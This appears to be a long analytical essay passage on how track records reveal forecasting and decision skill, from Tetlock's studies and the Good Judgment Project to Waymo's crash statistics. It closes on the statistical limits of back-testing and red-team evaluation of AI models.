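The experts predicted political and economic events, mostly one, three or five years ahead. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. For example, a government might lose, maintain or gain strength at the next election. A country's economy might grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more.

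Some accounts of the study, such as Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, give its size as about 28,000 predictions, and others as 82,361 probability estimates. These are almost certainly two ways of counting the same data. Forecasters gave three probabilities for each question, so 82,361 estimates would come from about 27,450 questions.

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination. His lowest benchmark was an imaginary chimpanzee that gives every outcome a one-in-three chance. Like the forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning, the chimpanzee is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. An expert can beat it only by knowing something about the particular case. If she is overconfident, her calibration will be worse than the chimpanzee's.

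### Experts against students, colleagues and formulas

Overall, the experts did only slightly better than the chimpanzee. They clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts Collins calls "truly woeful". But they were no more accurate in their own specialities than in other people's, and longer experience did not help. Simple formulas that extrapolated from the recent past did better than the experts, and more elaborate statistical models, which predicted each trend from its own past and from related trends, did better still.

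Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that his main finding was overconfidence. Fame seemed to make it worse. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues who worked "far from the limelight".

Kahneman and Klein are too harsh when they describe Tetlock's experts as no better than untrained newspaper readers. The people who matched the specialists were mostly specialists in something else, with similar education and the same habit of following world events. The undergraduates, the nearest thing to an untrained group, did much worse. Tetlock himself encouraged the harsher reading by writing that there was no reason to think leading scholars read emerging situations better than journalists or attentive newspaper readers. He later objected when people used his book to dismiss expert opinion on the consequences of Brexit,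 calling this a "somewhat dangerous misreading" in the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*.

The economist Bryan Caplan called the book "literally awesome" in *Tackling Tetlock*. But he also argued, as Collins reports, that the study made experts look worse than they are, because it asked hard questions with a narrow choice of answers and left out easy ones, such as whether an economy would grow by a million per cent. Suppose that on 100 hard questions experts give the correct outcome an average probability of 40%, compared with the chimpanzee's 33%. If Tetlock had added 100 easy questions on which experts gave the correct outcome 95%, their average would have risen to 67.5%, and the chimpanzee's would have stayed at 33%.

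How well experts do against chance therefore depends on which questions the researcher picks. Caplan's objection has less force against the comparison with formulas, which Collins considers the fairer standard. A formula that assumes things will go on as before also gets the easy questions right, so adding more of them would not have helped the experts catch up.

Collins also partly defends the experts on the grounds that they were filling in a survey and probably gave many answers off the top of their heads, with no public embarrassment if they were wrong. That could explain weak results in general, but it is less convincing about why they did no better in their own fields, where they should have been able to recall the most.

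### Foxes and hedgehogs

Of the traits Tetlock examined, only thinking style distinguished the better forecasters from the worse ones. He divided forecasters into hedgehogs and foxes, labels he borrowed from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing, such as a theory of how power works, and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and combine conflicting evidence. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs.

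Foxes also changed their minds more than hedgehogs did. Tetlock used the odds each expert had stated in advance to calculate how much a surprising outcome should change her confidence in her view of the world. Foxes made about 59% of that change and hedgehogs about 19%. If an expert's confidence should have fallen by 30 percentage points, a typical fox would have lowered hers by about 18 points and a typical hedgehog by about 6.

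Averaging helped hedgehogs the most. Their average forecast was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average forecast beat only about 70% of individual foxes. The two averages were about equally accurate. Hedgehogs held opposing theories, so their extreme errors tended to cancel out. The average forecast of hedgehogs who disagree may therefore be accurate even though most of them forecast poorly.

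Foxes also had a weakness, apparently because people who can imagine many different outcomes are at risk of believing in too many of them. Tetlock asked some of the experts whether Canada would break up, at a time when Quebec was about to vote on independence. He then split the question into detailed scenarios with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions. The probabilities should have added up to 1 both times. They did for the simple question, but for the scenarios they added up to 1.58 on average and 2.09 among foxes. After the foxes adjusted their answers to add up to 1, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

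A researcher who tests enough traits will by chance find one that seems to matter, so the difference between foxes and hedgehogs would be weak evidence on its own. But later studies of shorter-term forecasts have found that better forecasters give more complex reasons, weighing points on both sides, and update their beliefs more accurately.

### From the experts' failure to an impossible task

Kahneman and Klein concluded from Tetlock's results that the problem must lie in the environment, because the experts had failed so consistently to outdo novices. They argued that large-scale history is too complex to forecast over the long term, and wrote that "The task is simply impossible." As a thought experiment, they imagined that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The 20th century would surely have been very different, they reasoned, but nobody can say how.

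The inference is close to circular. Kahneman and Klein tell people to decide whether to trust experts by examining the environment in which the experts learned. But here they inferred that the environment was irregular from the experts' poor performance, then used that irregularity to explain the performance. If the only evidence that politics is irregular is that experts forecast it badly, the irregularity is not an independent reason to distrust them.

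Their own theory allows another explanation. Under it, skill requires both a regular environment and an opportunity to learn, and the experts may have lacked the opportunity even if politics was regular enough. Few of them can have had clear feedback before Tetlock scored their forecasts, and when he did, many explained their errors away. Some said they had nearly been right, although almost nobody excused a rival on the same grounds. Others said they had made "the right mistake", because it was better to be safe than sorry. People who interpret outcomes this generously will learn little from them, even if events are regular.

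Tetlock's data also contain direct evidence of regularity in world politics. The statistical models predicted the same events better than the experts did, so the past must have contained useful information that the experts failed to use. The foxes' better discrimination is also evidence of this. A forecaster can improve her calibration by being less bold, but to discriminate better she needs information about which events are more likely.

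These findings concern short forecasts, and Kahneman and Klein could reply that their claim is about long ones. But *Expert Political Judgment* does not support that claim either. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the book found accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the kind of event. It presented no data that could show whether forecasting beyond five years was futile.

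The thought experiment is a better argument because it does not depend on anybody's record. It shows that a forecaster in the 1870s could not have foreseen the twentieth century in detail. By 1935, however, all three men were prominent, and a forecaster could take them into account. It also has little bearing on outcomes that would have been much the same under other leaders. Some things in politics may be impossible to predict 50 years ahead while others are fairly predictable, and only testing forecasts of particular kinds of event can show which are which.

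### The Good Judgment Project

The first large test after *Expert Political Judgment* used shorter forecasts and much better conditions for learning. IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five research teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, usually about events more than a month but less than a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10% and 90%, so forecasters could not get good scores just by predicting near-certain outcomes.

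The organisers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes, so she has no reason to exaggerate or hedge.

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. IARPA had hoped a team might beat the plain average of the crowd's forecasts by 20% in the first year and by 50% in the fourth. In a later session of the Edge class, Tetlock said his team passed the fourth-year target in the first year and every year after.

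Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) attribute such gains to better forecasters, psychological interventions, statistical methods and finer scales for stating probabilities. Training people in probability and common biases improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 12%, according to research that Tetlock and colleagues cite. Selecting the best performers, whom the project called superforecasters, improved it by about 25% to 40%. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that in the first year, people in teams were on average 23% more accurate than people working alone.

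The most important evidence of skill is that the same people kept doing well. Tetlock and Gardner put the correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next at about 0.65. The equivalent figure for the investment advisers whose results Kahneman examined was 0.01. About 70% of superforecasters were still in the top 2% a year later, whereas only about 2% of them would have been there by luck alone. Some of this persistence probably came from the project putting superforecasters together in elite teams, but luck cannot explain a correlation of 0.65.

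Small differences between probabilities were also informative. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used 888,328 forecasts from the tournament to study how much precision adds to a forecast's value. Tetlock and colleagues cite this study as evidence that better forecasters distinguish more degrees of uncertainty. If politics over the next few months were too irregular for skill, distinguishing a 60% chance from a 65% one would have no benefit.

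Some of the project's famous results do not measure individual skill, because they came from algorithms that averaged many people's forecasts and then pushed the average towards 0% or 100%. Suppose two people start from an even chance, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies a forecast of 70%. Someone who had both pieces should say about 84%, because each piece multiplies the odds by seven-thirds. If the two people relied on the same evidence, 70% would still be right. Tetlock therefore recommends a bigger push when the forecasters' viewpoints are more diverse.

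The forum post *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* originally credited superforecasters with a result against other experts. After discussion, its text changed to credit the project's best aggregation method instead. The correction is sensible because a combined forecast can be excellent even when none of the individual forecasters is, just as the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was better than nearly every hedgehog's own.

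The tournament shows that judgment about world politics can be skilled, at least for forecasts up to about a year ahead. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, which is further evidence that such events are partly regular. The tournament also suggests why the earlier experts did so badly. Its forecasters answered precise questions, learned the outcomes within months and received scores they could not dispute, whereas a professor who comments on foreign affairs may never get any of these. But the tournament changed many things at once and attracted different people, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to better feedback. Questions that close within a year also cannot test whether anyone can forecast events 25 years ahead.

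### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

A small part of Tetlock's original project tested long-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, he asked some forecasters about events 5, 10 and 25 years away, and the last of those forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues say these questions were only an occasional extra because few people had expected to find any skill at 25 years.

The questions concerned things that change slowly. In each year, forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidate countries would officially declare itself a nuclear power after at least one test explosion. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Tetlock wanted questions of middling difficulty, between the obvious, such as whether Iceland will build a bomb, and the impossible, such as who will be the American president in 25 years.

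Forecasters counted as specialists if they had studied the subject professionally. The others were also highly educated, which makes them a demanding comparison group. All of them spent only about a minute on each country.

Tetlock and colleagues reanalysed the forecasts in a commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, using the area under the curve (AUC), the measure of discrimination that medical researchers applied to the radiotherapy model. Here the AUC is the chance that a forecast for a country that went nuclear was higher than a forecast for one that did not. The curve shows how many cases a government would catch, and how many false alarms it would raise, if it acted on every forecast above a given threshold. A government that acted whenever the specialists' five-year forecast was above 30% would have caught 82% of the cases of proliferation and raised a false alarm in 4% of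 the others. A lower threshold would catch more cases but raise more false alarms. The AUC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds.

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' AUC was 0.98 for five-year forecasts and 0.97 for 25-year forecasts, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, specialists and generalists did about equally well, and their AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The chance of ranking a pair of cases wrongly therefore rose from 2% to 3% for nuclear specialists and from 14% to 25% for everyone who forecast borders. Even the 25-year border forecasts were much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

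The AUC measures only the order of the forecasts. A forecaster who halved all her probabilities would keep the same AUC but might become badly calibrated. The Brier scores, which also penalise poor calibration, gave a similar result. On nuclear weapons, the specialists averaged 0.034 over the three horizons and the generalists 0.057. A forecaster who knew how often proliferation would occur, but nothing about individual countries, would have scored about 0.08. The specialists therefore had less than half of that forecaster's error, and the generalists about three-quarters of it. On borders, both groups had about three-quarters of the equivalent forecaster's error, and the generalists did very slightly better than the specialists.

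When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of proliferation, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. This suggests they had not predicted proliferation everywhere, as people with a professional interest in the danger might. The average 25-year forecasts show where the two groups differed.

| Country | Became a declared nuclear power | Specialists' average forecast | Generalists' average forecast |
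|---|---|---|---|
| India | yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | no | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | no | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | no | 6% | 14% |
| Japan | no | 5% | 10% |
| South Korea | no | 5% | 10% |
| Taiwan | no | 1% | 7% |

The generalists' averages also put the three countries that went nuclear at the top, but with Pakistan only two points above Iraq. Those averages would have been enough for someone who needed only a ranking. The specialists put a wide gap between those three countries and the rest, which would matter to a government deciding where to act.

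### How much rests on three countries

The study had very few forecasters. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including 4 specialists in nuclear weapons. In 1997 there were 34, including 11 specialists in nuclear weapons and 9 in borders or secession.

The small number of events is a more serious weakness. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and only Pakistan did so within five years of the forecasts, when it tested its weapons in 1998 after the forecasts of 1997. The figure of 82% therefore probably means that nine of the 11 specialists gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance. The five-year AUC of 0.98 measures how well the specialists ranked Pakistan above the other countries, while the 25-year AUC of 0.97 covers all three cases. Because the two figures depend on different events, the difference between them is poor evidence about how fast foresight fades.

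The statistical evidence for the specialists' advantage is weaker than it looks. Tetlock and colleagues compared the groups' Brier scores on 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon, and found a difference far too large to be chance if the combinations were independent. But they were not. A specialist who understood Pakistan in 1997 would have done well on it at all three horizons, and several specialists may have learned about it from the same colleagues.

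The scale was also crude, since forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Many of those zeros were easy, because an attentive newspaper reader could have ruled out Sweden or Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues checked whether the easy countries had produced the specialists' advantage. The advantage remained when they looked only at the three countries that went nuclear, and also when they added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya.

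They are less convincing when they suggest that specialists also reasoned more logically about risk over time. If the chance of an event is f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 10% risk every five years compounds to 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most people raised their forecasts too little as the horizon grew. Tetlock and colleagues say the nuclear specialists came closest to the formula, but in their regression, specialist status had no significant effect on how closely people followed it.

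### Why nuclear weapons may be easier to forecast than borders

In a comment that Tetlock and colleagues discuss, the political scientist Daniel Treisman attributes the difference between the two subjects to "causal regularity". A country that wants a bomb has to meet fairly specific requirements, whereas borders change in many ways that depend on local circumstances. Knowing how Eritrea separated from Ethiopia does not help much in forecasting whether Quebec will separate from Canada. Treisman expects expertise to be most useful where causes are moderately regular, because outsiders can forecast as well as specialists when causes are very regular, and nobody can forecast well when they are very irregular. Spence and Brucks similarly expected expertise to help most with moderately structured problems.

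Treisman also questions whether events further in the future are always harder to forecast. In his research, the effect of economic development on democracy was easier to predict over the long term than over the short term. This could happen because a country that is growing rich may become more democratic eventually, but the year in which it does so depends on events such as a leader's death, a scandal or a protest.

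Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions might reproduce most of what the nuclear specialists knew. They are whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, force or economic help could make it give up the programme. The risk is high if the answer is yes to the first two and no to the others. One specialist who reasoned this way in 1997 thought that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, that North Korea was five to ten years away, and that Israel and the United States would make it hard for countries in the Middle East to get nuclear weapons.

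Another commentator, Etel Solingen, thinks that many generalists relied on a single theory, in which states cannot trust their protectors and will eventually want their own nuclear weapons. The forecasts fit this fairly well. Generalists gave higher probabilities than specialists to most of the countries the theory would pick out, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. Tetlock and colleagues describe the better forecasters as foxes, who also considered domestic politics and the power of sanctions.

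These specialists could not have learned by trial and error as weather forecasters do, because few countries had built a bomb and a forecaster sees the outcome of a 25-year forecast only once or twice in a career. They must have relied on knowledge of engineering, other countries' histories and deliberate reasoning. Their success does not contradict Kahneman and Klein's conditions, which apply to intuition, but it does show that a lack of personal feedback does not rule out skill.

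Treisman's explanation could become as circular as Kahneman and Klein's. He proposed it after seeing the results, and almost any difference in accuracy could be attributed to a difference in regularity. His version has some independent support, though, because building a bomb requires fissile material, money and years of work, all of which an outsider can look for in advance. To test it properly, researchers would have to rate the regularity of each topic before seeing the forecasts.

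Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought commit to numerical predictions in advance. A sceptic might predict that specialists will have no advantage beyond five years, give or take 0.1 standard deviations. A more hopeful researcher might predict an advantage of 0.20, give or take 0.15. The nuclear specialists' advantage was 0.40, which differs from the sceptic's prediction by four times his margin, but from the other researcher's by only one and a third times the margin given. If both had made these predictions beforehand, the sceptic would have had to concede much more.

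### Iran and other near misses

Specialists, on average, put Iran's chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years at 52%. Iran did not become one, so the forecast counts as a fairly large error in the scoring. But if the true chance was about half, 52% was an excellent forecast, and we cannot determine the true chance from a single outcome.

Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores under different outcomes. Of the countries they considered, they judged that only Iran's case could plausibly have gone the other way. If they counted Iran as a nuclear power from 2008, the specialists' advantage rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed, everyone's scores would have been much worse and the advantage would have fallen to 0.36. The later commentary says the advantage would vanish quickly if an Iranian bomb set off a chain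 reaction in the Arab world and beyond, but it gives no calculation for that wider spread.

These exercises do not show that the specialists succeeded by luck, since their success holds up under the changes that Tetlock and colleagues calculated. But the researchers chose the alternative histories themselves and judged informally how plausible each one was. The experts in *Expert Political Judgment* also defended their errors as near misses, so anyone who makes allowances for the error on Iran should also discount forecasts that were only narrowly right.

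Nuclear war is a more extreme case. In 1997, the specialists in nuclear weapons gave a 5% chance that somebody would use one in combat within ten years, and the generalists gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, though they would have scored worse if somebody had. Both groups thought nuclear weapons would probably not be used, so the outcome does little to show which group had judged the danger better.

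### Superforecasters and the progress of AI

AI progress provides a test of whether people who forecast one subject well, as the superforecasters did, can be trusted on another. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

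Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd took part in a forecasting panel alongside superforecasters, experts and members of the public. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. This was well above the averages of all three groups, but AI reached 53% a year before that date.

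These misses are correlated. Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster trend would last. Anyone who expected a return to the slower trend would have been too low on mathematics, programming and revenue together, so the results are closer to one large error than to many separate ones. Most forecasters did correctly predict that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

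Still, the error concerned an important subject, and the superforecasters' habits may have contributed to it. Starting from the base rate and expecting little change works well for most political questions, but it hurts accuracy when a trend is accelerating. Tetlock and colleagues had similarly worried that their own best long-range forecasters might be so well adapted to ordinary periods that they would fail to foresee an extreme event. Todd's comparison fits this idea but cannot confirm it, because the general public made the same mistake without the superforecasters' training.

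Knowledge of AI did not make people reliable forecasters either. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium problems. The company leaders did best, but they had seen systems that the public had not, and they could partly decide how fast their companies moved. Todd's finding is therefore weak evidence that the leaders are good forecasters in general.

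Someone choosing AI forecasters in early 2025 by their record in geopolitics would have picked one of the least accurate groups. The superforecasters' record was genuine, but they had earned it mainly on political questions that closed within a year. In Hogarth's terms, AI progress was a different target setting.

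## How long a track record must be before it shows skill

The Good Judgment Project's forecasters answered hundreds of questions in four years, enough for researchers to rule out luck as the reason the same people kept doing well. Few professionals produce outcomes at that rate. An executive who buys companies for her firm may make four acquisitions a year. Even if acquisitions follow regular patterns and she gets accurate feedback on each one, she may not make enough of them in her whole career to show an outsider that she is skilled.

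### Telling a skilled judge from a guesser

Suppose a guesser would judge 50% of acquisitions correctly, and the executive judges 60% correctly. An outsider testing her skill must first decide how often he is willing to be wrong. A common choice is to mistake a guesser for a skilled judge no more than 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% test) and to recognise a skilled judge 80% of the time (80% power).

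In 150 independent decisions, a guesser gets 75 right on average. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is the square root of 150 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6.1. Only about 5% of guessers score above 85, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the average, so the outsider can set the pass mark at 86. The executive gets 90 right on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and will pass nearly four times in five.

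The general formula for the number of decisions is:

n = [(1.645·√(p₀(1−p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the guesser's hit rate and p₁ is the judge's. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For 60% against 50%, the numerator is 0.822 + 0.412, or about 1.235. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 153. For 55% against 50%, the answer is about 617, so halving the judge's advantage roughly quadruples the length of the record she needs.

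| Judge's hit rate, against 50% for a guesser | Decisions needed | At one a day | At four a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 8 days | 2 years |
| 60% | about 150 | 5 months | 38 years |
| 55% | about 620 | 20 months | 155 years |
| 51% | about 15,500 | 42 years | nearly 3,900 years |

A short record is also poor evidence that someone lacks skill. After five years the executive has made 20 acquisitions, and she would need 15 successes to pass the 5% test. Someone who is right 60% of the time gets that many only about one time in eight, so a board that dismissed everyone who failed the test would dismiss most of its skilled executives.

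Measuring the average gain instead of counting hits can shorten the wait, because it takes into account the size of each success or failure. If the gains and losses follow a bell curve, the same skill would show up in the average after about 96 acquisitions, which would still take 24 years at four a year.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

Some professionals nearly always succeed, and people mainly want to know how often they fail badly. Suppose a surgeon performs 300 operations of one kind and no patient dies. If each operation carries a risk p of death, the chance of n operations without a death is (1−p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper bound on the death rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 operations, the bound is about 1%.

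A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death may have a true death rate well below 1%, but a surgeon with a 1% rate would also have such a run about one time in twenty. If the usual death rate for the operation is 0.5%, 300 operations without a death aren't enough to show that she is at least as good as average. She would need 600 without a death, or about 950 with one death, because the upper bound on the death rate after one death in n operations is about 4.7/n.

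### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take 3.9 million miles without one, which the same fleet could drive in two months.

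Showing that the cars are safer than people takes much longer, unless they are very much safer. Kalra and Paddock used this formula, with the same 5% test and 80% power:

n = λ₁ · [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

λ₀ is the human rate per mile and λ₁ is the rate for the driverless cars. If the cars really had 20% fewer deaths, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to show it. For a 20% reduction in injuries the figure is 161 million.

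Ten years later, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has driven almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. It had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) in Fortune. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, puts the American death rate for 2024 at 1.20 per 100 million miles, which lowers the required death-free distance to 250 million miles.

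However, Waymos have been involved in fatal crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes one in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it entered a car park, landed in front of another car and was killed. With even one death in 271 million miles, the upper bound is about 1.75 per 100 million, well above the national rate. For a fair comparison, this death has to be counted even if the Waymo did nothing wrong, because the human death rate also includes people who hit a blameless driver. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test deaths separately.

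The evidence on injuries is far stronger than the evidence on deaths. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 1,023 crashes that injured someone. Its cars were in about 182, which is 82% fewer. Chance alone would move a count of 1,023 up or down by about 32, so it can't explain a difference of 841. At the national death rate, the same distance would produce about three deaths, and a count of three can easily fall to one by chance.

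Results for single cities show the same contrast. Waymo (2026) reported a statistically significant 86% reduction in injury crashes in Atlanta after only 5.4 million miles, over which typical drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. By the end of June its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there without a serious crash, which Waymo lists as a 100% reduction. But the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22, so this record alone doesn't rule out that Waymo's cars have serious crashes more often than human drivers do.

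An independent study supports the result on injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. For all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, the reduction was 68%. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

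Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since many of the same mistakes cause both. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries where human drivers would have had about 58, which makes fewer deaths more likely. This is still an inference, because a car could be excellent at avoiding ordinary collisions but have a rare fault that kills people.

### Why a long record may contain little evidence

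The calculations so far assume that each outcome is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose an investor makes 150 bets in 15 groups of ten, and each group consists of bank shares that rise and fall together with interest rates. If m is the number of bets in a group and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, the record is worth about this many independent bets:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 150 bets are equivalent to about 27 independent bets. If the shares in each group always moved together, the bets would be equivalent to only 15.

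Picking the best of many judges can make luck look like skill. Imagine 1,000 fund managers with no skill, each with an even chance of beating the market in any year. After five years, about 31 of them will have beaten it every time. Each of these records would be statistically significant at the 5% level if that manager were the only one examined. After ten years, there is a 62% chance that at least one manager still has a perfect record. Most real funds do worse than the market, but even if each manager had only a one-in-three chance of beating it each year, about four would succeed five years running. An investor who hears only about those four cannot tell from their records that they were lucky.

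Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 managers are skilled and make good decisions 60% of the time, while the rest do so half the time. If an outsider tests them all on 150 decisions, about 16 skilled managers and 49 unskilled ones will pass, so about three-quarters of those who pass will have no skill. Testing those 65 again on 150 new decisions would leave about 13 skilled managers and two or three lucky ones. The second test works because the outsider chose the managers before seeing the new results. For the same reason, the superforecasters' continued success after their selection was much better evidence of skill than their first year's scores.

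Easy cases lengthen a record without adding much evidence. If anyone could get 100 of 150 decisions right, only the other 50 can distinguish a skilled judge from a guesser. A judge who gets 60% of those 50 right will score about 130 out of 150, compared with about 125 for a guesser, and would pass a significance test at the 5% level only about one time in three. Driverless cars also had easy cases in San Francisco, where, according to a study cited by Scanlon and colleagues, early testing took place in areas with lower crash rates than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars moved into busier districts, and the human crash rate where they drove was over 30% above the average. Comparing both periods with the county average would have overstated the cars' safety in the early period and understated it in the later one.

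A track record must also be longer when the baseline is harder to beat. In Hoops and colleagues' study of critically ill children, 85% of blood cultures came back negative. A clinician who predicted 90% of such results correctly would need eight cases to show that she was better than a coin toss. To show that she was better than someone who always predicted "negative", she would need about 280 cases, twice as many as the study had.

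Human drivers are a fairly weak baseline, because they include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. A car that drove no better than a sober person would therefore beat the average. Waymo says that nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive, so it can't calculate their crash rate. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that compared its cars with both the newest human-driven vehicles and human-driven vehicles in general. Property damage claims were 86% lower than for the newest vehicles and 88% lower than for human-driven vehicles in general, so at least that change of baseline made little difference.

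### Testing an AI system on past cases

An AI system can build a record much faster than a person. The executive would need 38 years to make 150 acquisitions, but a model could judge the files of thousands of past acquisitions in a day, if somebody had kept the files and recorded the outcomes. Researchers call this back-testing. It can't recover outcomes that nobody could observe because of earlier decisions, such as how well a firm's rejected applicants would have performed there.

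Even thousands of cases may be too few when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the reasoning behind the rule of three to tests that try to make a model produce harmful answers. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of finding none.

Suppose instead that the tester wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000, and thinks the two rates equally likely. She tries 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test set, and gets no harmful answers. This would happen 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower one, so the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. If the two possible rates were one in 100 and one in 200, the same result would reduce the probability of the higher rate to 7%.

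A better test can give more evidence than a longer one. Kaur gives the example of an attack that would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one only 10% of the time. If the attack fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts in a row without a harmful answer, assuming an unsafe model answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one once in 2,000. The attack's success rates are invented, and a tester would need an independent way to estimate them. An attack that succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe models would not help to tell them apart.

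Back-testing makes it easy to try many rules and keep the luckiest. A developer who tests 200 worthless trading rules on the same 150 past decisions can expect the best one to get about 92 right, a hit rate of 61%, which is as good as the skilled executive's. If he reports only that rule, his customers won't know that he tried 199 others. He needs to test the chosen rule on cases he didn't use to choose it.

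Leakage is a particular problem for AI systems because the text a language model learns from may include reports of how the past cases ended. Suppose a model remembers the outcomes of 20% of the acquisitions in a test and guesses the rest, with an even chance of being right each time. It will be right about 60% of the time, and a larger test will only make its apparent skill look more certain. Removing company names may not help if the model can recognise a deal from its price and date. A model that can search the web may also find an article written after the event.

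The safest remedy is to test the model on cases whose outcomes nobody knew when its training ended, and to keep later information from it. For decisions about the future, that means recording its answers and waiting for the outcomes. A model can make many forecasts at once, so testing it may not take 38 years, but checking its forecasts of an acquisition's five-year results still takes five years. Many forecasts made on the same day may also depend on the same recession or election, and so count as far fewer independent forecasts.

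### Copies that fail together

If one of a hospital's 50 doctors holds a mistaken belief, it affects mainly that doctor's patients, whereas 50 copies of one AI model are likely to share the mistake. Running all the copies on the same case can show whether their answers are consistent, but matching answers don't count as independent evidence that the answer is right.

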